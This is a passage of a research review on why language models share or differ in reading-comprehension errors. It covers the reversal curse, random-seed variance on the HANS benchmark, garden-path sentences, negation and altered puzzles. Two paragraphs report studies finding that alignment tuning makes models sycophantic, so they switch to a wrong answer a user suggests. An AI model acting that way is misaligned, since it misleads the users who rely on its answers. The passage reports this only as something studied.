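Diffusion language models offer another test. The most common kind, the masked diffusion model, learns to restore a random share of tokens hidden during training, using the visible tokens on both sides. To write an answer, it fills in a row of hidden tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. After training on "The owner's new chef is Marta", a next-token model often cannot say who Marta is, an error called the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that masked diffusion models have this problem much less. They prove, under stated assumptions, that learning a fact in one direction also reduces the loss in the other, because both directions use some of the same parameters.

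The reversal curse is good evidence that an objective can cause a shared failure, but it concerns recalling facts from training, not understanding a passage in the prompt.

Diffusion models also make errors of their own. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, tested two of them on short factual questions. LLaDA answered 3.9% correctly, compared with 10.3% for the similar-sized Llama 3, and Dream answered 6.0% correctly, compared with 9.1% for Qwen2.5. Some diffusion answers broke off early, and others drifted into an unrelated mathematics problem or coding lesson. The drift happened when the model had placed a common word or number later in the answer and then had to write text that led up to it.

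Neither pair of models isolates the effect of the training objective. LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained on different text. Dream started from Qwen2.5's parameters, and *MDPO* (2025) reports that Dream's diffusion training used 580 billion tokens, after 18 trillion tokens of next-token training for Qwen2.5.

Similar benchmark averages don't show whether two models miss the same items. The best model in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) came within one percentage point of a comparable Llama, and a newer one in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) is competitive with Qwen2.5. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes more relevant figures, from a comparison of two next-token models with diffusion models built from them. One task is to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop,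 Tom gave a drink to", where the answer, Anna, follows from the text. The other is to complete a span of years with a later year.

The table compares the share of items both models got right with two calculated values. The first is the product of their accuracies, which is the share expected if their errors were independent. The second is the lower of the two accuracies, which is the largest share possible.

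| Task and pair | Both right | If errors were independent | If errors overlapped fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Qwen and Dream | 86.1% | 86.2% | 90.2% |
| Names, Llama pair | 84.9% | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Years, Qwen and Dream | 88.4% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| Years, Llama pair | 78.9% | 78.5% | 83.2% |

In all four cases, the errors look almost independent, even though each diffusion model inherited its partner's parameters. This is surprising if pretraining text determines which items a model will miss. But the next-token models missed only 3% to 6% of these very simple items, so the figures rest on few errors, which may reflect chance more than lasting weaknesses. The result needs repeating on harder reading questions.

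### What post-training does to shared errors

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a model into a useful assistant, including instruction tuning and training on human preferences. In Goel and colleagues' comparison, every pair of models became more alike after instruction tuning. The cause may be similar instruction data or only the models' greater confidence.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this directly by swapping fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. They fine-tuned each model separately on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, three times each, and measured 32 human-like biases. One of these, belief bias, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows, which is close to a comprehension failure.

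The fine-tuned models grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction dataset. On a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean no clear grouping, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. The pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Pretraining therefore had an effect that a new instruction dataset did not remove, although 0.104 is still a weak grouping. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, objective and pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which of these was responsible.

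Other errors become common only after post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained-only models almost never change their answers in response to misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, but tuned models do. Signs of the bias were already present in the pretrained models, and tuning made them three to five times stronger.

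*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a similar change in Llama 3.1. Mostly the same parts of the network were involved before and after tuning, but tuning strengthened those that carry a stated opinion and hardly affected those that retrieve the answer. Several tuned models may therefore agree with a user who remarks that the chef hired someone, even if they read the sentence correctly.

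Different developers' post-training can also push models in the same direction. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could draw answers at random with given probabilities. Pretrained models were already unreliable at this, and instruction tuning made the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models worse, although their developers had used quite different methods. For OLMo 2, whose developers published every stage, the distance between the requested and actual distributions rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three stages of post-training. Further training on code, without instructions, did not have this effect.

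Coding models show a comparable change. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), models had to fill a gap in a program. Unneeded code accounted for 10% of the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder's failures and 48% of its instruction-tuned version's. For DeepSeek-Coder, the share rose from 42% to 94%. The pretrained and tuned versions still solved mostly the same problems. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) likewise found that tuned models' performance closely tracks that of their pretrained versions across tasks.

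Post-training thus keeps much of a model's earlier pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but it also adds habits that other developers' models acquire. Two assistants may give the same wrong answer to a reading question because of a weakness left from pretraining or a habit added in post-training. Comparing their pretrained-only versions on the same question would help show which is the cause.

### Is similar architecture the cause?

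Most of the evidence suggests that the transformer architecture is not the common cause. Mamba and RWKV models learned the same simple cues as transformers at about the same time, and an LSTM's grammar profile was closer to a small GPT-2's than a large GPT-2's was. Replacing a transformer with Mamba while keeping the same text and objective is therefore unlikely to remove most shared failures.

A broader version of the claim is still plausible. Transformers, Mamba, RWKV and LSTMs are all neural networks that learn by making many small adjustments to their parameters, while the 5-gram model, which learns by counting, had different weaknesses. This shared way of learning may matter as much as the text. The objective is another plausible cause, since changing it reduces particular failures, most clearly the reversal curse.

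All of this evidence is indirect for reading comprehension. The controlled experiments mostly used small models and measured losses, word probabilities or preferences between sentences. None of them tested whether models still chose the same wrong answers about a passage after only one factor was changed.

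## Why can near-identical models fail differently?

Two models with the same training text, architecture and objective sometimes make different errors because training involves chance. Some or all of the network's parameters start at random values, and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Changing only the seed can take a model from failing every item of some type to getting two thirds of them right.

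### A test for three shortcuts

The best-known example again involves natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using shortcuts, or heuristics, based on shared words. They built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three of them.

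| Heuristic | A sentence is assumed to imply | Sentence | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Anything built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

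HANS has 10,000 items for each heuristic, and the heuristic gives the wrong answer on half of them. A model that relied entirely on the heuristics would score 0% on these misleading items, while guessing would score 50%.

MNLI, the usual training set for the task, contains few examples that contradict these shortcuts. Of its 392,702 examples, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could classify them correctly with another shortcut, such as treating a missing "not" as a sign of contradiction.

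McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: one that ignored word order, one based on an LSTM, one given each sentence's grammatical structure, and BERT. All four scored below 10% on most types of misleading item in HANS. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. Very different architectures seemed to share the same failure, and it seemed to come mostly from the training data, since adding HANS-like examples largely removed it.

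### One hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting values of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's ordinary test items, but accuracy on HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

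The table gives results for four types of misleading item.

| Sentence | False conclusion | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
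| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0 points |

The single BERT in the original HANS study scored 0% on subject-object swaps, but other runs did much better. From the original run alone, readers might have concluded that BERT could not learn from MNLI to tell who did what to whom.

But all 100 runs failed almost every item of the type in the table's last row, which has the same garden-path structure as "The chef hired last month worked overtime". They failed just as consistently on passives. So some failures in this experiment depend on the seed, and others do not.

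The runs also shared most of their errors on the ordinary test. All 100 runs got 6,526 of its 9,815 items right and 526 (5.4%) wrong. Some of the 526 arguably have the wrong label, and others require counting or knowledge of the world. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of items. Each run was wrong on about 16%, so a typical pair must both have been wrong on at least 12%. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been under 3%.

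### Many solutions that fit the training data

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the parameters that no small change can improve. If several fit the training data equally well but produce different predictions on unfamiliar sentences, the seed can determine which one a run reaches. The 261 examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic make up 0.07% of MNLI, so getting them all wrong would lower a model's training accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points.

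D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They contrast this with a structural failure, in which a misleading cue helps the model fit the training data. In one set of medical images, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a classifier could improve its score by detecting the ink. Retraining with new seeds can help distinguish the two, because a structural failure should recur across runs, while a failure due to underspecification should vary.

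The test is inconclusive when every run fails. The training data may reward the wrong answer, or it may be neutral while the learning method leads to the same shortcut every time, and a new seed won't help in either case.

### Separate regions of the loss landscape

A trained model can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter, with the loss as the height of the landscape at that point. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used this picture to compare the 100 BERTs. They blended the parameters of two runs, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

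θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

The two runs lie in the same basin if the loss stays low for every α, but a barrier separates them if the loss rises in between. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary MNLI items and grouped the runs by the size of the barriers between them. They found two clusters, which also differed on HANS.

| | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
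|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI items | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Misleading lexical overlap items | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger cluster use its syntax. Models in the larger cluster still often misunderstood the sentences, scoring well below the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to rely on the constituent heuristic, a shortcut that itself depends on grammatical structure.

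Cluster membership explains only about 29% of the variance in lexical overlap accuracy, based on each cluster's average and standard deviation. Most of the remaining variance is within the larger cluster. Models in the smaller cluster also did slightly worse on ordinary items, so the two kinds of solution were not quite equally good.

Longer fine-tuning does not always move a run into the better cluster. In a similar experiment on recognizing paraphrases, it moved some runs near the boundary into the better cluster, but runs well inside the worse cluster moved closer to its center. Better pretraining may help more. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different objective, did better on the items with misleading lexical overlap and formed no clear clusters.

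Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the runs differ. They joined the early layers of one BERT to the later layers of another and tested the result on MNLI. Joining one of the ten best runs on lexical overlap to one of the ten worst caused almost no loss of accuracy unless the first model supplied more than about 75% of the layers. Two runs from the same group worked well together wherever they were joined. The difference therefore lies mainly in the last quarter of the network, which makes sense because all the runs started from the same pretrained BERT.

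### Real differences and test-set noise

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because a run may just be lucky with the particular items in the test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated the two possibilities. Suppose that, across runs, item i has a probability εᵢ of being missed, and that missing one item makes a run no more likely to miss another. Scores on a test of n items will still vary between runs, with variance

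(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Jordan subtracted this amount from the observed variance and multiplied the remainder by n/(n − 1). The result estimates how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar items.

| Model and task | Standard deviation on the test | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, 60,000 runs | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| BERT-base, paraphrases, 1,000 runs | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
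| BERT-large, paraphrases, 1,000 runs | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

For the image classifier and BERT-base, most of the variation between runs was noise, so a developer who kept the best-scoring run would gain almost nothing on new items. BERT-large's runs did differ in quality. Real differences were also larger when the test data differed from the training data. Among image classifiers trained on photographs, the standard deviation excluding noise was 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 points on sketches.

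HANS also differs from the data its models were trained on, and the same reasoning shows that noise can't explain the results. With 1,000 subject-object swaps and an average accuracy of 19%, noise would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.19 × 0.81/1000), or 1.2 percentage points, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the random seed changed and found that results varied between runs by roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test items.

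### Repeating the pretraining

The 100 BERTs shared their pretraining, and McCoy and colleagues expected more variation if pretraining also differed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, the runs differed only in their starting parameters and the arrangement of the training text.

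Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, whose loss rose sharply during training. The runs agreed much less on individual questions. On two sets of school science questions, chance-corrected agreement between seeds was about 0.5 at the end of training. If models choose each of four options equally often, two runs give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Chance-corrected agreement among the 100 BERTs on ordinary MNLI items is about 0.9, assuming that the three labels are equally common. The lower agreement between the small models fits the prediction of more variation, but they also knew less about their questions, and guessing lowers agreement.

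Chance-corrected agreement between seeds was highest, at about 0.7, early in pretraining, when accuracy was still low. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs initially chose the same wrong default answer. If so, agreement can be high because models share a simple default, and can fall as they learn.

Larger models also have stable average scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports on a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose last tenth of training was repeated with three different sets of text. The three versions averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6% over ten tests, but their scores on a single test differed by up to 1.7 points. Because they shared 90% of their training, separate complete runs would probably vary more.

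### What the training data leaves undecided

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) show how shared failure and variation between seeds can have the same source. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

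The question examples in training fitted both rules. The models also practiced copying statements, and Qin and colleagues varied which statements they copied. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example, a structure called center embedding. With 50 seeds for each version of the data, every model scored 100% on new questions of the familiar kind. Their results on questions that distinguish the two rules depended on the copied statements:

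- **No center embedding:** all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule.
- **Only center embedding:** most runs learned the correct rule.
- **A mixture:** some runs never settled on a rule. Those that did scored close to either 0% or 100%.

The variety of grammatical structures also mattered. When the copied statements were center-embedded but had only 5 to 20 different structures, training was often unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the correct rule.

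The architecture and objective were the same throughout, so the data determined whether the runs failed together, succeeded together or split. These were tiny models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and larger ones may behave differently. But *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split in another artificial task, where models trained to add numbers formed separate high- and low-scoring groups when tested on longer numbers than they had seen in training.

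Similar training should therefore produce similar failures only when the training data and learning method together favor one solution, as they apparently did for passives and garden-path sentences in the 100 BERTs. If several solutions remain open, as with subject-object swaps, chance determines which one each model learns, so similar models can fail differently.

This also affects how to interpret an item that every model misses. Suppose each training run has a 20% chance of learning the right rule. Ten independent models would then all fail about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%. A failure shared by many separately trained models is therefore unlikely to be bad luck. However, fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model are not fully independent runs.

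### How many runs are enough?

One failed run shows only that a kind of model can fail. Even if n independent runs all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Runs, all of which fail | Share of runs that might still succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |

Five runs are therefore enough to conclude that more than half of such models fail, but you need about 30 to conclude that at least nine in ten do. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss with so few runs, since five of the BERT runs chosen at random would include none from the smaller cluster about half the time.

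The 95% margin of error for an average score over n runs is roughly 1.96 standard deviations divided by √n. Scores on subject-object swaps had a standard deviation of 17 points, so it takes about 12 runs to get the margin down to 10 points and about 45 to get it down to 5. For passives, where the standard deviation was 1 point, a few runs are enough. Since nobody knows the spread in advance, it makes sense to start with five to ten runs and add more if their scores differ widely.

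The runs must also vary every factor the conclusion generalizes over. A hundred fine-tunings of one BERT are evidence about that BERT, not about every model with the same pretraining recipe. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 separately pretrained BERTs so that researchers could test claims about the recipe. They also provided a statistical method that repeatedly resamples both the pretraining runs and the test items, with replacement, so that the spread of the resulting averages reflects uncertainty from both.

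Each of the 25 runs took about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips, and repeating the training of a leading model would take far more computing. Many comparisons therefore rely on one run of each kind of model. Algayres and colleagues compared eight designs this way, so some of the differences they found on rare words may come from the seed rather than the design.

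## Which comprehension failures recur across models, and what has removed them?

Models from different developers often have trouble with the same kinds of text, including garden-path sentences, negation and altered versions of famous puzzles. In some large models, reasoning before answering has removed much of the trouble with garden paths and altered puzzles, but negation errors were still common in October 2026. Most studies report an average score for each type of item, so they can show that models share a type of failure but not how often different models miss the same items.

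### Hard sentences with simple questions

The chef sentence has one of seven structures that Amouyal and colleagues chose because people find them difficult. Four are garden paths, and the other three place heavy demands on memory or logic. The table gives an example of each structure and the percentage of questions that people and GPT-5 answered correctly. The reasoning effort setting controls how much working the model generates before its answer.

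| Type | Sentence | Question (key) | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? (no) | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| Garden path | The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? (no) | 19% | 45% | 81% |
| Garden path | The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? (no) | 30% | 45% | 92% |
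| Garden path | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? (no) | 42% | 65% | 94% |
| Stacked negation | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? (yes) | 28% | 83% | 82% |
| Nested clauses | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? (the teacher) | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| Similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? (no) | 37% | 100% | 99% |

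Each high-effort figure is the low-effort score plus the gain that Amouyal and colleagues list for that structure. High effort raised GPT-5's overall average from 65.6% to 88.9%. All of that gain came from garden paths, where its score rose from 46.8% to about 88%.

People averaged only 28.3%, but they had to read and answer quickly. Each person saw one sentence, one word at a time for 400 milliseconds per word, and then had five seconds to answer. Missing the deadline counted as a wrong answer. The models had access to the whole sentence. The human scores show which sentences mislead people reading quickly, and a careful reader with the text on paper would presumably do much better.

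Some of the answer keys are also debatable. The deer sentence does not say what the man was hunting, and readers can reasonably assume it was the deer. Amouyal and colleagues also tested an unambiguous version of every sentence, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." On the unambiguous versions of sentences like this one, people matched the key only 19% of the time, and GPT-5, at low effort, 27%. Because most people still answered "yes" without the grammatical ambiguity, the key probably requires a stricter reading than they would normally give. Part of GPT-5's 55-point gain on the deer sentences may therefore come from taking the question more literally rather than from analyzing the sentence better.

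Sentences like the chef one are a sounder test, because strong models nearly always match the key when the wording is unambiguous:

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | "The chef which was hired last month …" | "The chef hired last month …" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 95% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 18% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 (90) | 93% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 (0.6) | 46% | 40% |
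| Qwen 3 (32) | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 98% | 65% |
| o3, low effort | 100% | 95% |

The Gemma and Llama rows are for instruction-tuned models, and the Qwen rows are for models answering without reasoning. In all three families, the smallest model did badly on both versions, so its errors are weak evidence about garden paths. The largest model could answer the question but was still misled by the garden path about half the time or more. This is the study's clearest evidence of a failure shared by models from different developers. The failure is not universal, since o3 hardly had the problem and an 11-billion-parameter Llama scored 79%, far above the larger Llama.

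Amouyal and colleagues didn't test any Anthropic models, any of Google's Gemini models or any models released in 2026, so their scores can't show whether the newest models still misread such sentences.

### Negation

Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found in 2020 that masked-word predictors such as BERT gave much the same completions for "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". In 2022, Abhilasha Ravichander, Matt Gardner and Ana Marasović tested negation in reading comprehension with CondaQA, a set of questions about what follows from a negated statement in a passage. Other versions of the passage paraphrase the negation, change what it applies to or remove it, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers correctly for every version. The best model was consistent 42% of the time, compared with 81% for people.

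In 2023, Truong and colleagues compared GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews this work and reports that larger models were no better and sometimes worse, and that only instruction tuning helped. It also reports that accuracy on statements with the same meaning changed sharply depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". The paper cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the instruction contained a simple negation.

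In the most recent large test, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into ordinary questions from six benchmarks. A model that can name the capital of Spain should be able to name a different city when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how often a model gave the same answer to the negated question, counting only questions it had answered correctly in their original form.

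| Model | Repeated its original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

All eight models, including two recent commercial ones, made this error often. When two models make it on the same item, they give the same wrong answer, because both repeat the correct answer to the original question. The averages don't show how often two models make the error on the same item. Some of the questions test general knowledge, but the error also appeared in two sets of questions about invented people. Every model repeated its earlier answer more than half the time in one set, and the rate ranged from 30% to 73% in the other.

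The unusual wording of the questions may explain some of the failures. People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a typo, as some people would. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the problem this explains. Another caveat is that GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether answers had changed, although its judgments matched those of human annotators about 98% of the time in a sample.

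Yoon and colleagues then looked inside several of the downloadable models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to see what happens when the "not" is added. Some attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side within a layer) gave less weight to words such as "Spain", so the network retrieved "Madrid" less strongly. Other parts of the network raised the probability of a stock alternative, such as "Paris". In one head, the weight on the key words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. The "not" had an effect in both cases, but it was sometimes too weak to change the answer.

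This fits the account of errors based on Bayes' rule, in which a model gives a strongly favored answer if the evidence against it is weak. The models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, and also when it was their stock alternative. A model that falls back on "Paris" should therefore be especially likely to fail when asked what is not the capital of France.

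Models can also agree on how to interpret an ambiguous negation. If a patient's file mentions no allergies, for example, one rulebook may count the patient as not allergic while another treats the matter as unknown. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on rules of this kind, where the right conclusion depends on what "not" means. When the instructions didn't specify the meaning, the two leading models in the test defaulted to the same reading. This wasn't a mistake, but both models would be wrong under a rulebook that intended another reading.

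### Altered versions of famous puzzles

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. Can all the chameleons end up the same color? The well-known answer is no. The starting numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by three. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by one and raises the other by two, which lowers each remainder by one, with 0 becoming 2. The three remainders therefore always differ, but if all 45 chameleons were one color, the remainders would all be 0.

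Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small changes to 97 famous puzzles, each intended to make the answer obvious. One puzzle is about whether purple, yellow and maroon chameleons can all become the same color, if two of different colors both change to the third when they meet. Raising the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15 makes the puzzle trivial, because each purple one can then meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

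| Model | Reasons before answering | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 79% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | No | 75% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 64% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 68% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 78% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77% | 49% |
| o1 | Yes | 87% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 88% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 94% | 63% |
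| o3 | Yes | 88% | 74% |

Every model did worse on the easy, altered puzzles than on the hard originals. To find out why, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with a new setting but the same logic. The chameleons, for instance, became fans of three football clubs who switch to the third club when they meet. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore caused at least part of the trouble, since the models could often handle the logic when the wording didn't point to a well-known solution.

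Human readers checked how much of the original solution appeared in the models' answers. GPT-4o copied it almost exactly and answered wrongly on 31 of the 97 altered puzzles, and o1 did the same on 22. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 gave the right answer for the wrong reason, an error the puzzle's score would not show. It worked through the remainder argument and found that the argument no longer ruled out the chameleons all becoming one color. It then concluded that this was possible, but didn't show how it could happen.

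Newer models have had the same problem with riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 well-known riddles and an altered version of each with the trick removed. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. One hundred adults also answered the riddles, on paper and with no time limit.

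| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on the altered riddles. About 91% of their errors on those riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The scores count any logically sound alternative answer as correct, so a narrow answer key is unlikely to explain the difference.

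Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well the models had memorized the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. The models' training text almost certainly contained these riddles many times, so this result is fairly direct evidence that shared text can lead different models to the same mistake.

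*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from several developers on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The leading models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the standard solution. A personal project, *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and 5.5) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.7 and 4.8) on 94 short prompts, including altered riddles. It reports that only a handful of the prompts still distinguish the models. That may mean the newer models have mostly solved the problem, but a prompt that every model failed would not distinguish them either.

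### When grammar allows two readings

Plausibility can mislead a model when the grammar determines the answer, as in the nested sentences about waiters and mailmen. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the grammar allows two readings and only plausibility favors one of them. One of the Turkish test sentences means roughly "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong." Either person could have run away, but reporters are more likely to chase the fashion model.

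In the experiment, 86 Turkish speakers read sentences like this and chose which person the clause described. They chose the person named first in the English word order, here the bodyguard, 65% of the time when that reading was more plausible and 26% of the time when it was not. Karakaş then compared the probabilities that three language models assigned to continuations matching each reading.

| | First person more plausible | Second person more plausible | Shift |
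|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 26% | +39 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Small DeepSeek model, adapted to Turkish | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 90% | −20 points |

None of the models' shifts is statistically reliable. Karakaş tested Qwen3 on only 20 sentences, ten of each kind, so even a shift as large as the human one would probably not have reached significance. A finer measure, based on how strongly Qwen3 preferred one reading, did show a significant shift in the wrong direction.

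All three models thus seemed to make little proper use of plausibility, but GPT-2 mostly chose the second person, Qwen3 mostly chose the first, and the DeepSeek model was split almost evenly. They would often have chosen differently for the same sentence, so models can share a weakness without giving the same answers. The choices are also preferences, not strictly errors, because both readings are grammatical. Karakaş tested no leading commercial model, and the people answered a question while the models did not, so the study provides little evidence about how current assistants would handle these sentences.

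### What has reduced these failures?

Making models larger has helped with some structures but not others. From the smallest pretrained Llama to the largest, accuracy rose from 33% to 88% on nested clauses and from 35% to 93% on sentences with similar nouns. On garden paths, both models scored 33%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses mainly strain memory, which language models have plenty of, while garden paths require the reader to discard an interpretation. They have not tested this explanation, and the Gemma models did not show the same improvement on memory-heavy sentences.

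For negation, the rate of repeated answers fell from 61% to 37% as model size increased within the Gemma family. That 37% was the lowest rate in the test, even though Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were better at answering the original questions, so general ability is evidently not enough to predict how a model will handle negation.

The effect of more varied training data is harder to judge because none of these studies changed only the pretraining text. The riddle results suggest that more text could even make the failures worse. Training on altered versions of a famous riddle might weaken the association with its usual answer, but more copies of the original strengthen it, and a larger sample of the web would probably add far more originals than altered versions.

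Instruction tuning has also had mixed results. The improvement in the 2023 negation tests came from it. Amouyal and colleagues' results on garden-path sentences include eight Gemma and Llama models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version did better in five pairs and worse in three, and only one of the eight differences was larger than seven points.

Reasoning before answering has produced the largest improvements. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5, whose garden-path score nearly doubled from low to high reasoning effort, with the same parameters, architecture and training data. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that researchers often trace basic failures of this kind to the attention mechanism and next-token training. Those may explain why GPT-5's low-effort answers were wrong, but they did not prevent the same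 network from reaching the right answer when it reasoned for longer.

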